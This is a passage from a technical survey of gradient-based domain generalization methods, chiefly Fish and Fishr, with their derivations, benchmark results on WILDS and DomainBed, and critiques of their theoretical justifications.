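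Fish avoids second derivatives with an idea from Reptile, a 2018 method for training models that adapt quickly to new tasks. Each iteration works as follows:

1. Copy the current weights $\theta$ to $\tilde\theta$.
2. Go through the training domains in random order. For each one, draw a batch, compute its gradient at the current $\tilde\theta$, and take a step of size $\alpha$ against it.
3. Move the original weights part of the way to the copy: $\theta\leftarrow\theta+\epsilon(\tilde\theta-\theta)$.

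The inner product arises because each step starts from where the previous one ended. With two domains, the first step uses $g_1$. The second step uses the gradient of domain 2 at $\theta-\alpha g_1$, and a Taylor expansion gives this as

$$g_2-\alpha H_2g_1+O(\alpha^2)$$

The two steps together therefore produce

$$\theta-\tilde\theta=\alpha(g_1+g_2)-\alpha^2H_2g_1+O(\alpha^3)$$

Had domain 2 come first, the second-order term would contain $H_1g_2$ instead. Since the order is random, the expected term is the average of the two, which is half the gradient of the inner product:

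$$\mathbb E[\theta-\tilde\theta]=\alpha(g_1+g_2)-\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\nabla(g_1\cdot g_2)+O(\alpha^3)$$

Moving towards $\tilde\theta$ thus lowers the average risk and raises the inner product, although the algorithm computes only ordinary gradients. With $m$ domains, every pair contributes such a term. Collecting them gives

$$\mathbb E[\theta-\tilde\theta]\approx\alpha m\Big[\nabla\bar R-\frac{\alpha(m-1)}{4}\nabla P\Big]$$

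Fish therefore behaves like the original objective with $\gamma=\alpha(m-1)/4$.

In Theorem 3.1, Shi and colleagues subtract the ERM part, $\alpha m\nabla\bar R$, from the expected movement and show that the cosine of the angle between the remainder and the gradient of $-P$ goes to 1 as $\alpha$ goes to zero. The theorem doesn't give the remainder's size. The remainder shrinks with $\alpha^2$ while the ERM part shrinks with $\alpha$, so smaller steps make Fish follow the inner product more accurately but reduce the inner product's influence relative to the ERM part. With five inner steps and $\alpha=10^{-4}$, a setting Shi and colleagues used, $\gamma$ is 0.0001, and the inner-product term can noticeably change the update only in directions where the loss curves sharply. The derivation also assumes plain gradient steps, whereas most of their experiments used Adam, an optimizer that rescales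 each weight's step.

The user can no longer choose $\gamma$ freely, because $\alpha$ and the number of steps determine it. Shi and colleagues derived a variant, SmoothFish, that computes the ERM part separately and multiplies the remainder by an adjustable factor. A factor of 0 gives ERM and a factor of 1 gives Fish. They tried factors from 0 to 10 on four WILDS datasets, and the value made little difference. If that holds down to a factor of 0, Fish's gains on those datasets came from something other than the inner product.

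### A four-feature example

Shi and colleagues illustrate the method with a problem that has four binary features, $f_1$ to $f_4$, two training domains and one test domain. Each domain contains the same three groups of examples:

| Share of examples | Label | Features, training domain 1 | Features, training domain 2 | Features, test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
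| 40% | 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| 10% | 1 in 30% of cases, otherwise 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |

A model that predicts the label from $f_1$ is wrong only on the 7% of examples that have $f_1=1$ and label 0, so it scores 93% in every domain. Predicting from $f_2$ scores 97% in the first training domain, and predicting from $f_3$ scores 97% in the second. A linear model can use both $f_2$ and $f_3$ and score 97% in training. The table gives the accuracy and the learned weights for each method.

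| Method | Weights on $f_1,f_2,f_3,f_4$ | Bias | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 2.8, 3.3, 3.3, 0.0 | −2.7 | 97% | 57% |
| Fish, and equally direct optimization of the inner product | 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.0 | −0.4 | 93% | 93% |

The weights have only one decimal, too few to recompute the accuracies, but the data are enough to explain them. Since $f_4$ is always 0 in training, its weight stays at zero. The model therefore gives the positive examples in the test domain the same output as the mixed group in the last row. A model that classifies the mixed group as negative is right for 70% of that group, but it misclassifies all the positive test examples and reaches only 57% test accuracy. Classifying the mixed group as positive instead lowers training accuracy by 4 points and raises test accuracy by 36.

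The inner product favours $f_1$ because only the gradients for $f_1$ and the bias contribute to it. The gradient for the weight on $f_2$ is exactly zero in the second domain, where $f_2$ is always 0, and the same holds for $f_3$ in the first domain. But Fish has hardly fitted the data. Treated as a logistic regression, the model gives the positive training examples a probability of only about 55%. Large errors keep the gradients large, which the objective favours.

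Shi and colleagues use this example as an objection to IGA. No linear model does better in either training domain than the combination of $f_2$ and $f_3$, so both domain gradients and IGA's penalty are zero at that solution. IGA is therefore identical to ERM and fails in the same way. V-REx would not help either, because the two domains are mirror images and have equal risks. The inner product is also zero there, so any advantage of Fish must come from the path training takes to reach that point.

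### Coloured shapes and the role of the domains

A larger synthetic test, CdSprites-N, has $N$ training domains, each containing squares and ovals. In each domain, all squares are one colour and all ovals are another. At test time, the colours from all the domains appear at random, so only shape is informative. All methods reached 100% training accuracy. Fish and direct optimization of the inner product exceeded 90% test accuracy with 10 or more domains, and Fish trained about ten times faster. ERM stayed near chance up to about 20 domains and needed 40 to reach 95%. Reptile, which takes its inner steps on batches from a single domain, stayed at 50% for every $N$.

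Shi and colleagues also ran Fish with its batches grouped at random rather than by domain. On CdSprites with 10 domains, accuracy fell from 100% to 50%. The effect was smaller on real images:

| Method | FMoW | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 31.7 | 77.5 | 85.5 | 66.5 |
| Fish | 34.3 | 77.6 | 85.5 | 68.6 |
| Fish, random groups | 33.4 | 77.7 | 83.9 | 66.5 |

On OfficeHome, the gain over ERM disappeared without the domain labels. On the FMoW satellite images, training with random groups kept almost two thirds of the gain over ERM, so the inner loop itself produced much of that gain.

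If $\epsilon=1$, the model moves all the way to the copy, and Fish becomes ordinary training on batches from one domain at a time. The expansion no longer holds, because the inner loop in effect runs for the whole of training and the higher-order terms are no longer small. Shi, Seely and colleagues (2022) tested this setting with three learning rates in *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization*, the conference version of the paper. It did worse than ERM every time on VLCS, PACS and OfficeHome, by as much as 8 points on OfficeHome, so the partial move in step 3 matters.

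### Fish on WILDS

The conference paper covers six WILDS datasets. Each score below uses the benchmark's own measure, and higher is better. The researchers also reran ERM on their own system.

| Dataset | ERM, WILDS | ERM, rerun | Fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| PovertyMap | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Camelyon17 | 70.3 | 70.5 | 74.7 |
| FMoW | 32.3 | 30.9 | 34.6 |
| CivilComments | 56.0 | 58.1 | 75.3 |
| iWildCam | 31.0 | 25.1 | 22.0 |
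| Amazon | 53.8 | 53.3 | 53.3 |

Fish has the best score on three WILDS datasets, about ties on Amazon, and does much worse than the benchmark's ERM on PovertyMap and iWildCam, so Shi and colleagues are generous in calling it the best algorithm on WILDS overall. Their own ERM run did just as badly on PovertyMap, which suggests a difference in set-up rather than a failure of Fish. Their appendix still describes Fish as the best method on that dataset.

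Sampling partly explains Fish's largest gain, which was on CivilComments. Shi and colleagues used the benchmark's 16 groups as domains, and Fish takes one step per sampled group. Rare groups therefore count as much as common ones, whereas ERM weights groups by their size. A reweighting baseline reached 69.2 and group DRO reached 70.0, so resampling could account for roughly two thirds of the gain over ERM. Fish's remaining lead of about 5 points is larger than the variation between runs.

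On Camelyon17, which contains tumour images from five hospitals, Fish led the rerun ERM by 4.2 points, but the runs varied so much that this lead has a standard error of about 4.4 points. Shi and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with different hospitals held out. Fish was more accurate than ERM on three of the four test hospitals, by 2.5 to 8.0 points, and less accurate on the fourth, by 1.7 points. The results also depended on how long the model was trained with ERM before Fish began, which is therefore another hyperparameter to tune. Accuracy on Camelyon17 averaged 79.1% when the starting model had seen 10% of the data and 63.5% when it had trained to convergence. On FMoW, the corresponding accuracies were 21.7% and 32.7%.

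Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Fish struggles to beat ERM when there are many domains. Each inner loop covers only five of the 5,008 reviewers in Amazon's training set, and ten cameras on iWildCam. Covering more domains per loop didn't help. On iWildCam the score stayed at 23.7 with 5, 10 or 20 cameras, and on CivilComments 20 steps did slightly worse than five. Some penalties can still help when there are many domains, since quantile risk minimization lowered the loss on iWildCam's test cameras.

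### DomainBed scores for Fish and the masks

Ramé and colleagues collected the scores of the masking methods and Fish on DomainBed. With training-domain selection, accuracy in percent was:

| Dataset | ERM | AND-mask | SAND-mask | Fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 51.5 | 51.3 | 51.8 | 51.6 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 | 97.6 | 97.4 | 98.0 |
| VLCS | 77.5 | 78.1 | 77.4 | 77.8 |
| PACS | 85.5 | 84.4 | 84.6 | 85.5 |
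| OfficeHome | 66.5 | 65.6 | 65.8 | 68.6 |
| Terra Incognita | 46.1 | 44.6 | 42.9 | 45.1 |
| DomainNet | 40.9 | 37.2 | 32.1 | 42.7 |
| Average | 66.6 | 65.5 | 64.6 | 67.1 |

Both masks do worse than ERM on average, and the one meant as an improvement does worse than the original. They fall furthest behind ERM on DomainNet, which has five training domains as different as infographics and photographs. Gradients from such domains probably have opposite signs for many weights, so the masks block much of the learning.

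Fish beats ERM by 2.1 points on OfficeHome and 1.8 on DomainNet but trails it by 1.0 on Terra Incognita. Its average lead is 0.5 points, up from 0.1 in the 2021 preprint. Fish's scores are the same in both versions. The lead grew because the average ERM score that Shi and colleagues copied from DomainBed fell from 67.0% to 66.6% between DomainBed's two releases.

With test-domain model selection, Fish averages 69.1% and ERM 68.7%. Fish keeps its gain on DomainNet, where it scores 43.4% against ERM's 41.3% and ranks first among the 18 methods that Ramé and colleagues compare. It loses its gain on OfficeHome, where it scores 66.0%, with a standard error of 2.9 points, against ERM's 66.4%. Ramé and colleagues also estimate that Fish takes $m$ times as long to train as ERM, because each update steps through the domains one after another.

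### Fluctuating directions and later methods

Shi and colleagues tracked the normalized inner product between gradients from different domains during training. It rose under Fish but not under ERM on CdSprites, and on five WILDS datasets it was higher for Fish than for ERM at convergence. Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching*, instead measured the angle between the model's actual update and each domain's gradient. On Colored MNIST and PACS, these angles fluctuated considerably under Fish, and the angles to different domains were less correlated with one another than under ERM. Do and colleagues attribute this to Fish's inner loop, which steps through the domains one after another, so a single pass can favour some of them.

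Their remedy, POGM, trains a separate copy of the model on each domain from the same starting weights. This gives one movement $h_i$ per domain, with average $\bar h$. The update $d$ is the solution of

$$\max_d\ \min_i\ h_i\cdot d\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \|d-\bar h\|\le c\,\|\bar h\|$$

It has the largest possible inner product with the domain that benefits least, but stays within a set distance of the average movement. The solution has the form

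$$d=\bar h+c\,\|\bar h\|\,\frac{h_\pi}{\|h_\pi\|},\qquad h_\pi=\sum_i\pi_ih_i$$

where the weights $\pi_i$ are non-negative and sum to 1. The computer only has to find these $m$ numbers and never needs second derivatives. The "Pareto" in the name refers to solutions that cannot improve in one domain without getting worse in another. At $c=0$ the update is just the average.

With test-domain selection, POGM averaged 71.7% on DomainBed, compared with 70.8% for Fishr, 69.1% for Fish and 68.7% for ERM. It beat ERM on all five datasets of real images, by 4.4 points on VLCS and 3.6 on OfficeHome. Do and colleagues report results with training-domain selection only in their tests of individual settings, where the average ranged from 64.6% to 66.9%, around ERM's 66.6%. The run with the smallest allowed distance from the average movement should be close to ERM, but it scored 28.1% on DomainNet, compared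 with ERM's 40.9%. Training a separate copy on each domain may therefore lower accuracy by itself when the domains differ this much.

In *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2025) argue that the direction on which gradients agree often comes from spurious features, so following it can reinforce those features. Colored MNIST supports this. When the linear model starts at zero, its gradients in the two domains are −0.6 and −0.8 for colour, and −0.5 in both for shape. Colour therefore contributes 0.48 to the inner product and shape only 0.25, and AND-mask keeps both gradients.

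Cho and colleagues instead propose GENIE, an optimizer that ignores domain labels. For each weight, it estimates how consistent the gradient is from batch to batch, then rescales the updates so that a few weights cannot dominate training. With training-domain selection, it averaged 72.6% over PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome and Terra Incognita, against 68.9% for ERM. Cho and colleagues did not run Fish or the masks in the same experiments, so their results show that balancing the updates can help but do not test their claim that aligning gradients reinforces spurious features.

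## Matching gradient variances: Fishr, 2021 to 2022

IGA, AND-mask and Fish average the gradients within each domain before they compare domains, which hides how much the gradients vary between examples in the same domain. For example, the gradient for one weight might be 0.2 for every image in one domain, while in another it is −1.0 for half the images and 1.4 for the other half. Both domains have an average gradient of 0.2, but in the second the two halves push the weight in opposite directions. Fishr, which Ramé and colleagues presented at a 2022 conference, compares the variances of the per-example gradients.

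### The penalty and the training procedure

Let $g_e^i$ be the gradient of the loss on example $i$ of domain $e$, and $g_e$ the average over the domain's $n_e$ examples. The gradient variance of the domain is

$$v_e=\frac{1}{n_e-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n_e}(g_e^i-g_e)^2$$

The square applies to each weight separately, so $v_e$ has one entry per weight. Fishr adds to the average risk the squared distance between each domain's vector and the mean vector $\bar v$:

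$$\frac1m\sum_{e=1}^m R_e+\lambda\,\frac1m\sum_{e=1}^m\|v_e-\bar v\|^2$$

Ramé and colleagues liken this to CORAL with gradients in place of features. Unlike CORAL, Fishr leaves out the covariances. The largest head in their experiments has 706,905 weights, and its covariance matrix would have about 500 billion entries. On Colored MNIST, where computing the full matrix for the head was feasible, using it (69.1%) did no better than using the variances alone (69.5%).

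In DomainBed, Fishr computes the penalty only for the head, because the per-example gradients of a whole ResNet-50 did not fit in memory. *Moment Alignment* (Chen, Si and colleagues, 2025) derives a simple formula for these gradients when the head outputs class probabilities. The gradient for the weights of class $c$ is $(p_c-y_c)\,z$, where $z$ is the feature vector of the example, $p_c$ is the predicted probability of class $c$, and $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. Because the gradient depends on $z$, the penalty still changes the feature extractor.

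Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a batch from every domain and compute the average risk.
2. For each domain, compute the head's gradient on each image separately, and the variance $v_e$ of these gradients.
3. Update a moving average of the variances, $u_e\leftarrow\gamma u_e+(1-\gamma)v_e$.
4. After a warm-up with plain ERM, add $\lambda$ times the penalty, computed from the $u_e$, to the average risk. Then update the whole network.

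The warm-up lets the network learn predictive features before the penalty begins. In DomainBed, Ramé and colleagues drew its length from 0 to 5,000 steps, where 5,000 is the whole run. They drew $\lambda$ from 10 to 10,000 on a logarithmic scale and $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99.

Fishr uses a moving average because one batch gives a noisy estimate. In Colored MNIST, the penalty has to detect a difference between training domains of only 10 percentage points in how often colour agrees with the label. With 64 images per domain, the standard error of that difference is about 6 points. A moving average with $\gamma=0.95$ is as precise as about 39 batches, which cuts the standard error to 1 point.

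The moving average also makes the penalty stronger. Gradients reach the network only through the newest batch, scaled by $1-\gamma$. Ramé and colleagues divide $u_e$ by $1-\gamma$ to cancel this factor, intending $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ to act independently. But the penalty squares the differences, so the division multiplies the penalty by $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which leaves a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ in its gradient. For the same $\lambda$ and the same gap between domains, the gradient is therefore 10 times as strong at $\gamma=0.9$ as without a moving average, and 100 times as strong at $\gamma=0.99$.

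Fishr adds little training time or memory in the original implementation. On PACS with a ResNet-50, it added 2.7% to training time and 0.2% to memory. On DomainNet, whose 345 classes require a much larger head, it added 6.5% to training time and 7.0% to memory. Chen and colleagues measured much larger increases with a small vision transformer. On PACS, a step took 0.68 seconds, against 0.36 for ERM, and memory use rose from 6.9 to 14.1 GB. The gradients of a seven-class head take up little space, so the extra memory probably comes from the implementation.

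### Fishr as V-REx on many weightings of the data

Ramé and colleagues justify the penalty partly by showing that it equalizes risks. Take two classes, a label $y$ of 0 or 1 and a predicted probability $p$ for label 1. The head has a bias $b$ and a weight $w_k$ for each feature $z_k$. The gradients of the cross-entropy on one example are

$$\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial b}=p-y,\qquad \frac{\partial\ell}{\partial w_k}=(p-y)\,z_k$$

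If one leaves out the step of subtracting the mean, the variances in domain $e$ are

$$\mathbb E_e\big[(p-y)^2\big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb E_e\big[(p-y)^2z_k^2\big]$$

The entry for the bias is the mean squared error of the predictions, so matching it across domains amounts to V-REx with squared error in place of cross-entropy. The entry for $w_k$ is the same error with each example weighted by the square of its $k$-th feature. For each feature, Fishr therefore applies V-REx to a reweighted version of the data.

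Fishr can detect differences between domains that V-REx misses. Suppose a feature is 1 for half the images in each of two domains and 0 for the rest. In the first domain, the squared error is 0.10 on both halves. In the second, it is 0.04 on the images with the feature and 0.16 on the others. The average error is 0.10 in both domains, so the bias entries match. The entries for the feature's weight are 0.05 and 0.02, and Fishr penalizes this difference. But Fishr also penalizes domains that differ only in how common a feature is. If the error is 0.10 everywhere but the feature appears in half the images of one domain and a quarter of the images of the other, the entries for its weight are 0.05 and 0.025.

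A model whose only input is colour shows how the penalty acts on a spurious feature. On the pooled Colored MNIST training data, ERM would train the model to give a probability of 0.85 to the label that the colour indicates. The model's squared error is then $0.8(0.15)^2+0.2(0.85)^2=0.1625$ in the 80% domain and 0.0925 in the 90% domain. At a probability of 0.5, the error is 0.25 in both domains. The bias entries match only at 0.5, where the model ignores colour.

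Fishr subtracts the mean gradient, so in the colour-only model the variance for the colour weight is 0.16 in one domain and 0.09 in the other, however strongly the model relies on colour. Only the bias entry still discourages that reliance. When Ramé and colleagues applied the penalty to the head, test accuracy on Colored MNIST was 69.5% with or without subtracting the mean. When they applied it to the feature extractor, accuracy was 73.8% with subtraction and 69.1% without.

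On the four-feature problem of Shi and colleagues, Fishr reached the same 93% test accuracy as Fish, with a weight of 2.0 on the stable feature $f_1$ and 1.2 on each of the unstable features $f_2$ and $f_3$. Equal gradient variances do not rule out ERM's solution, however. As a model uses $f_2$ and $f_3$ to fit the positive examples perfectly, the gradients of those examples shrink to zero. Only the mixed group still has gradients, and it is the same in both domains, so the penalty vanishes too. Fishr's success must therefore come from the path that training takes, as it does for Fish.

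### From gradient variance to curvature

The other justification concerns the shape of the loss around the final weights $\theta^*$. It starts from the inconsistency score that Parascandolo and colleagues introduced with AND-mask. Let $N_A$ be the set of weights that one can reach from $\theta^*$ along a path on which the risk in domain $A$ stays within $\epsilon$ of $R_A(\theta^*)$. The score is

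$$I^\epsilon(\theta^*)=\max_{A,B}\ \max_{\theta\in N_A}\ |R_B(\theta)-R_A(\theta^*)|$$

It is large when weights that are about as good as $\theta^*$ in one domain have a very different risk in another.

Ramé and colleagues assume that $\theta^*$ is a minimum of the risk in every domain. All domain gradients are then zero, and near $\theta^*$ the Hessians determine how the risks rise. With $\delta=\theta-\theta^*$ and a small $\epsilon$, the score becomes

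$$\max_{A,B}\Big[R_B(\theta^*)-R_A(\theta^*)+\max_{\frac12\delta^\top H_A\delta\,\le\,\epsilon}\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H_B\,\delta\Big]$$

Suppose the Hessians are diagonal, with positive entries $h_i^A$ and $h_i^B$. Changing weight $i$ by $\delta_i$ raises the risk in $A$ by $t_i=\frac12h_i^A\delta_i^2$ and the risk in $B$ by $t_i\,h_i^B/h_i^A$. The $t_i$ may add up to at most $\epsilon$, and the risk in $B$ rises most if all of it goes to the weight with the largest ratio. The score is therefore

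$$\max_{A,B}\Big[R_B(\theta^*)-R_A(\theta^*)+\epsilon\,\max_i\frac{h_i^B}{h_i^A}\Big]$$

For example, let the risks be 0.2 in $A$ and 0.3 in $B$, and let two weights have curvatures of 2 and 1 in $A$ and 4 and 10 in $B$. With $\epsilon=0.01$, the risk gap contributes 0.1 and the larger curvature ratio, $10/1$, contributes $0.01\times10=0.1$, for a score of 0.2. Parascandolo and colleagues had assumed that both risks are zero, which leaves only the curvature term. V-REx reduces only the risk gap, while Ramé and colleagues argue that Fishr reduces both terms.

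The argument has two weak points even before gradient variances come in. First, it assumes weights that are optimal in every domain, but ERM's weights on Colored MNIST are not, because each training domain alone would favour relying on colour to a different degree. Second, the score depends on ratios of curvatures, whereas Fishr penalizes squared differences. Curvatures of 0.001 and 0.1 have a ratio of 100 but a squared difference of only 0.01. Curvatures of 10 and 12 have a ratio of 1.2 but a squared difference of 4, so Fishr penalizes them far more even though they matter less to the score.

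Ramé and colleagues use the Fisher information to connect gradient variances with Hessians. This matrix is the average of $gg^\top$, where $g$ is the gradient on one example, with labels drawn from the model's predicted probabilities. It approximates the Hessian for a whole network and equals it for the head. In the two-class head, an example contributes $p(1-p)z_k^2$ to the Hessian entry for $w_k$. The empirical Fisher uses the actual labels instead, which takes much less computation, and the contribution becomes $(p-y)^2z_k^2$. The diagonal of the empirical Fisher is the gradient variance computed without subtracting the mean.

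The approximation depends on this change of labels. If a share $q$ of the examples with given features has label 1, the average of $(p-y)^2$ over them is

$$p(1-p)+(q-p)(1-2p)$$

This equals the Hessian's $p(1-p)$ only if the model's probability is correct ($p=q$) or is one half. In the colour-only model with a probability of 0.85, the Hessian entry is $0.85\times0.15=0.1275$ in both training domains, while the gradient variances are 0.1625 and 0.0925. The Hessian entries are identical because the head's Hessian does not depend on the labels and the colours are equally common in both domains. Exact Hessian matching would therefore not discourage this model from using colour, and Fishr does so only because the gradient variance approximates the Hessian inaccurately.

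Kunstner, Balles and Hennig show in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019) that the empirical Fisher does not generally capture second-order information, and they argue that the conditions under which it would are unlikely in practice. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) also describes it as considerably less useful than the true Fisher as a measure of curvature. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation holds only under strong assumptions, in particular that the predictions converge to the true label probabilities, and say they give up theoretical guarantees for efficiency.

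Ramé and colleagues defend their method empirically. For a network trained with ERM on Colored MNIST, they measured the cosine similarity between the gradient variances and the diagonal of the Hessian. In the two training domains it was 0.999998 and 0.999991 for the head, and 0.997 and 0.996 for all weights. But cosine similarity ignores the lengths of the vectors. For the colour-only model, it would be exactly 1 in both domains if the mean were not subtracted, even though the gradient variances differ by 76% between domains and the Hessians are identical. They report no such measurement on photographs.

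On Colored MNIST, the squared distance between the diagonals of the two domains' Hessians was 0.29 with ERM and 0.00027 with Fishr, and the squared gap between the risks fell from 0.01 to 0.000004. The curvatures did match, but a network that stops using colour would have similar curvatures in both domains for that reason alone.

In *Understanding Hessian Alignment for Domain Generalization*, Hemati, Zhang and colleagues (2023) give a separate reason for matching the head's Hessians. A head's excess risk is the amount by which its risk exceeds the best possible risk in a domain. For nearly optimal heads, they bound the difference in excess risk between a training domain and a new one by the distance between the two domains' Hessians. The theorem assumes that the same head is optimal in both domains, which is the invariance that IRM is designed to find.

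### Fishr on Colored MNIST

Ramé and colleagues took the network and hyperparameters that Arjovsky and colleagues had tuned on the test domain for IRM, and replaced only the penalty. The table gives accuracy in percent over 10 runs. The last column gives the same trained network's accuracy on grey test images.

| Method | Training domains | Test domain | Grey test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 86.4 | 14.0 | 71.0 |
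| IRM | 71.0 | 65.6 | 66.1 |
| V-REx | 71.7 | 67.2 | 68.6 |
| Fishr, all weights | 69.6 | 71.2 | 70.2 |
| Fishr, head only | 71.0 | 69.5 | 70.2 |
| Fishr, feature extractor only | 65.6 | 73.8 | 70.0 |

Fishr beats V-REx by 4.0 points when applied to all weights and by 2.3 points when applied only to the head. Both leads are larger than the standard deviations between runs, which are at most 1.5 points for these three methods. ERM has the highest score on grey images in the table, so its network had also learned shape, but colour overrode shape in its predictions.

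The version that uses only the feature extractor looks best, at 73.8%, but this accuracy is a sign of overcorrection. A network that ignores colour would have the same accuracy in all three columns. Compared with its accuracy on grey images, this one does worse when colour agrees with the label and better when colour is reversed, so it uses colour in the opposite direction. The pattern is stronger in the best method of Hemati and colleagues, which estimates the Hessian by random sampling and also matches average gradients. It reached 74.0% at test, which they describe as near-optimal, but only 61.7% in training.

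The ranking changed when Ramé and colleagues removed the noise that flips 25% of the labels, so that shape alone determined the label. ERM then scored 91.8% at test and IRM only 82.2%. V-REx and head-only Fishr tied at 95.3%, which fits the reading of head-only Fishr as a form of V-REx. The other two versions of Fishr scored about 93.5%.

The two methods also scored about the same in a harder variant by Hemati and colleagues, in which each training domain draws 95% of its images from one class. Fishr scored 35.5%, V-REx 35.1% and ERM 16.7%, all worse than random guessing.

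### DomainBed under two selection rules

Ramé and colleagues ran Fishr under the DomainBed protocol and took the scores for ERM and CORAL from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | ERM, test-domain selection | CORAL, test-domain | Fishr, test-domain | ERM, training-domain selection | CORAL, training-domain | Fishr, training-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
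| Colored MNIST | 57.8 | 58.6 | 68.8 | 51.5 | 51.5 | 52.0 |
| Rotated MNIST | 97.8 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| VLCS | 77.6 | 77.7 | 78.2 | 77.5 | 78.8 | 77.8 |
| PACS | 86.7 | 87.1 | 86.9 | 85.5 | 86.2 | 85.5 |
| OfficeHome | 66.4 | 68.4 | 68.2 | 66.5 | 68.7 | 67.8 |
| Terra Incognita | 53.0 | 52.8 | 53.6 | 46.1 | 47.6 | 47.4 |
| DomainNet | 41.3 | 41.8 | 41.8 | 40.9 | 41.5 | 41.7 |
| Average | 68.7 | 69.2 | 70.8 | 66.6 | 67.5 | 67.1 |
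| Average without Colored MNIST | 70.5 | 71.0 | 71.1 | 69.1 | 70.1 | 69.7 |

With test-domain selection, Fishr has the best average of the 18 methods that Ramé and colleagues compare. Three quarters of its 2.1-point lead over ERM comes from Colored MNIST. Without that dataset, Fishr leads ERM by 0.6 points and CORAL by 0.1 points. It is the only one of the 18 methods that beats ERM on all five real-image datasets, by margins of 0.2 points on PACS to 1.8 on OfficeHome. The difference exceeds the standard errors on VLCS, OfficeHome and DomainNet.

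With training-domain selection, which Ramé and colleagues consider less realistic, Fishr's average is 0.5 points above ERM's, equal to Fish's and 0.4 points below CORAL's. Fishr gains almost nothing on Colored MNIST because this rule again picks models that rely on colour. On the test domain with reversed colours, Fishr scores 10.1%, compared with 58.9% under test-domain selection.

### What the moving average and the variances contribute

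Ramé and colleagues removed and replaced parts of Fishr on two datasets, and also added a moving average of the risks to V-REx. The table gives accuracy in percent, with models selected using the test domain. "Mean matching" is IGA's penalty applied to the head.

| Method | Moving average | Colored MNIST | OfficeHome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | – | 57.8 | 66.4 |
| V-REx | no | 67.0 | 65.7 |
| V-REx | yes | 68.6 | 65.5 |
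| Mean matching | yes | 65.2 | 67.2 |
| Fishr | no | 59.8 | 67.5 |
| Fishr | yes | 68.8 | 68.2 |
| Fishr and mean matching | yes | 70.7 | 68.3 |

Without the moving average, Fishr loses 9 points of its 11-point lead over ERM on Colored MNIST and falls far behind V-REx. When both methods use a moving average, they are 0.2 points apart. Fishr's advantage over V-REx in DomainBed therefore comes from the datasets of real images. On OfficeHome, Fishr leads V-REx by 2.7 points with the moving average and 1.8 without it.

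Ramé and colleagues attribute the effect of the moving average to batches that are too small to show a slight difference between domains. When they used batches of 25,000 images in the IRM set-up, Fishr reached 69.5% without the moving average. Another possible cause is that the moving average multiplies the strength of the penalty by 10 to 100. In the IRM set-up $\lambda$ was about 91,000, while the DomainBed search stops at 10,000, so without the moving average the search may never have tried a strong enough penalty.

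Matching gradient variances did better than matching gradient means, by 3.6 points on Colored MNIST and 1.0 on OfficeHome. Matching both gave the best scores, adding a further 1.9 points on Colored MNIST and 0.1 on OfficeHome. The further gain on Colored MNIST comes from the domain with reversed colours, where the standard errors are about 3 points. The warm-up matters little. It raised Fishr from 58.6% to 59.8% on Colored MNIST before the moving average was added, and left its OfficeHome score at 67.5%. Widening the search range for $\lambda$ to 100,000 changed the overall average by no more than 0.1 points under either selection rule.

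### Re-runs by other researchers

Hemati and colleagues ran Fishr with leave-one-domain-out selection and compared it with published DomainBed scores. Fishr reached 78.2% on VLCS, 85.4% on PACS and 67.8% on OfficeHome, or 1.0, 2.4 and 2.1 points above ERM. CORAL was slightly better than Fishr on VLCS (78.7%) and OfficeHome (68.5%) but 2.8 points worse on PACS. Hemati and colleagues did not finish running Fishr on DomainNet, where several other penalties do badly.

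Chen and colleagues re-ran ERM, CORAL and Fishr in the same set-up. They fine-tuned a small vision transformer on five DomainBed datasets, leaving out OfficeHome and DomainNet, and tried five hyperparameter draws per method instead of 20. With test-domain selection, Fishr averaged 71.2%, ERM 69.2% and CORAL 68.7%. Without Colored MNIST, Fishr's lead over ERM shrinks from 2.0 to 0.7 points, much as in the original results. With training-domain selection, Fishr averaged 68.6%, ERM 68.1% and CORAL 67.0%. Fishr's largest gain over ERM was on PACS (81.0% against 79.5%), and it was 0.3 points behind ERM on Terra Incognita. CORAL was 5 points behind ERM on Terra Incognita, though it had been ahead there with a ResNet-50.

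In the same paper, Chen and colleagues tested the penalties on problems where a spurious feature correlates with the label, and measured accuracy on the worst group of examples. They froze the features, processed them so that a single head should be optimal in every domain, and trained only that head. Fishr raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 86.1% on Waterbirds, where the background correlates with the type of bird, and from 68.8% to 71.6% on MultiNLI, where negation words correlate with a contradiction between two sentences. On CelebA, where the label is hair colour and the spurious feature is gender, Fishr lowered worst-group accuracy from 72.2% to 69.6% and average accuracy from 78.8% to 74.0%.

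## What each penalty enforces and when that amounts to invariance

Every method so far imposes some condition on the training domains to steer the network away from spurious features. We can compare these conditions by whether meeting them makes the label's distribution given the features, $P_e(Y\mid\Phi)$, the same in every domain. Krueger and colleagues call features with this property equipredictive. They cite a proof by Koyama and Yamaguchi that, under fairly general assumptions, the most informative equipredictive features give the lowest worst-case risk over the domains.

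This standard gives up accuracy when the user knows something about the test domain. Suppose colour agrees with the label in 90% of cases in half of all domains and in 10% of cases in the other half. A classifier that uses only colour errs half the time, while one that also uses the domain errs 10% of the time. A theorem by Zhu and colleagues bounds this gap of 0.4. The gap is at most the probability that the two classifiers disagree, which is 0.5 here. It is at least that probability weighted by the margin of the domain-informed classifier, the difference between its two highest label probabilities. The margin here is 0.8, so the lower bound is exactly 0.4. The penalties below are for users who lack such knowledge of the test domain.

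### The penalties side by side

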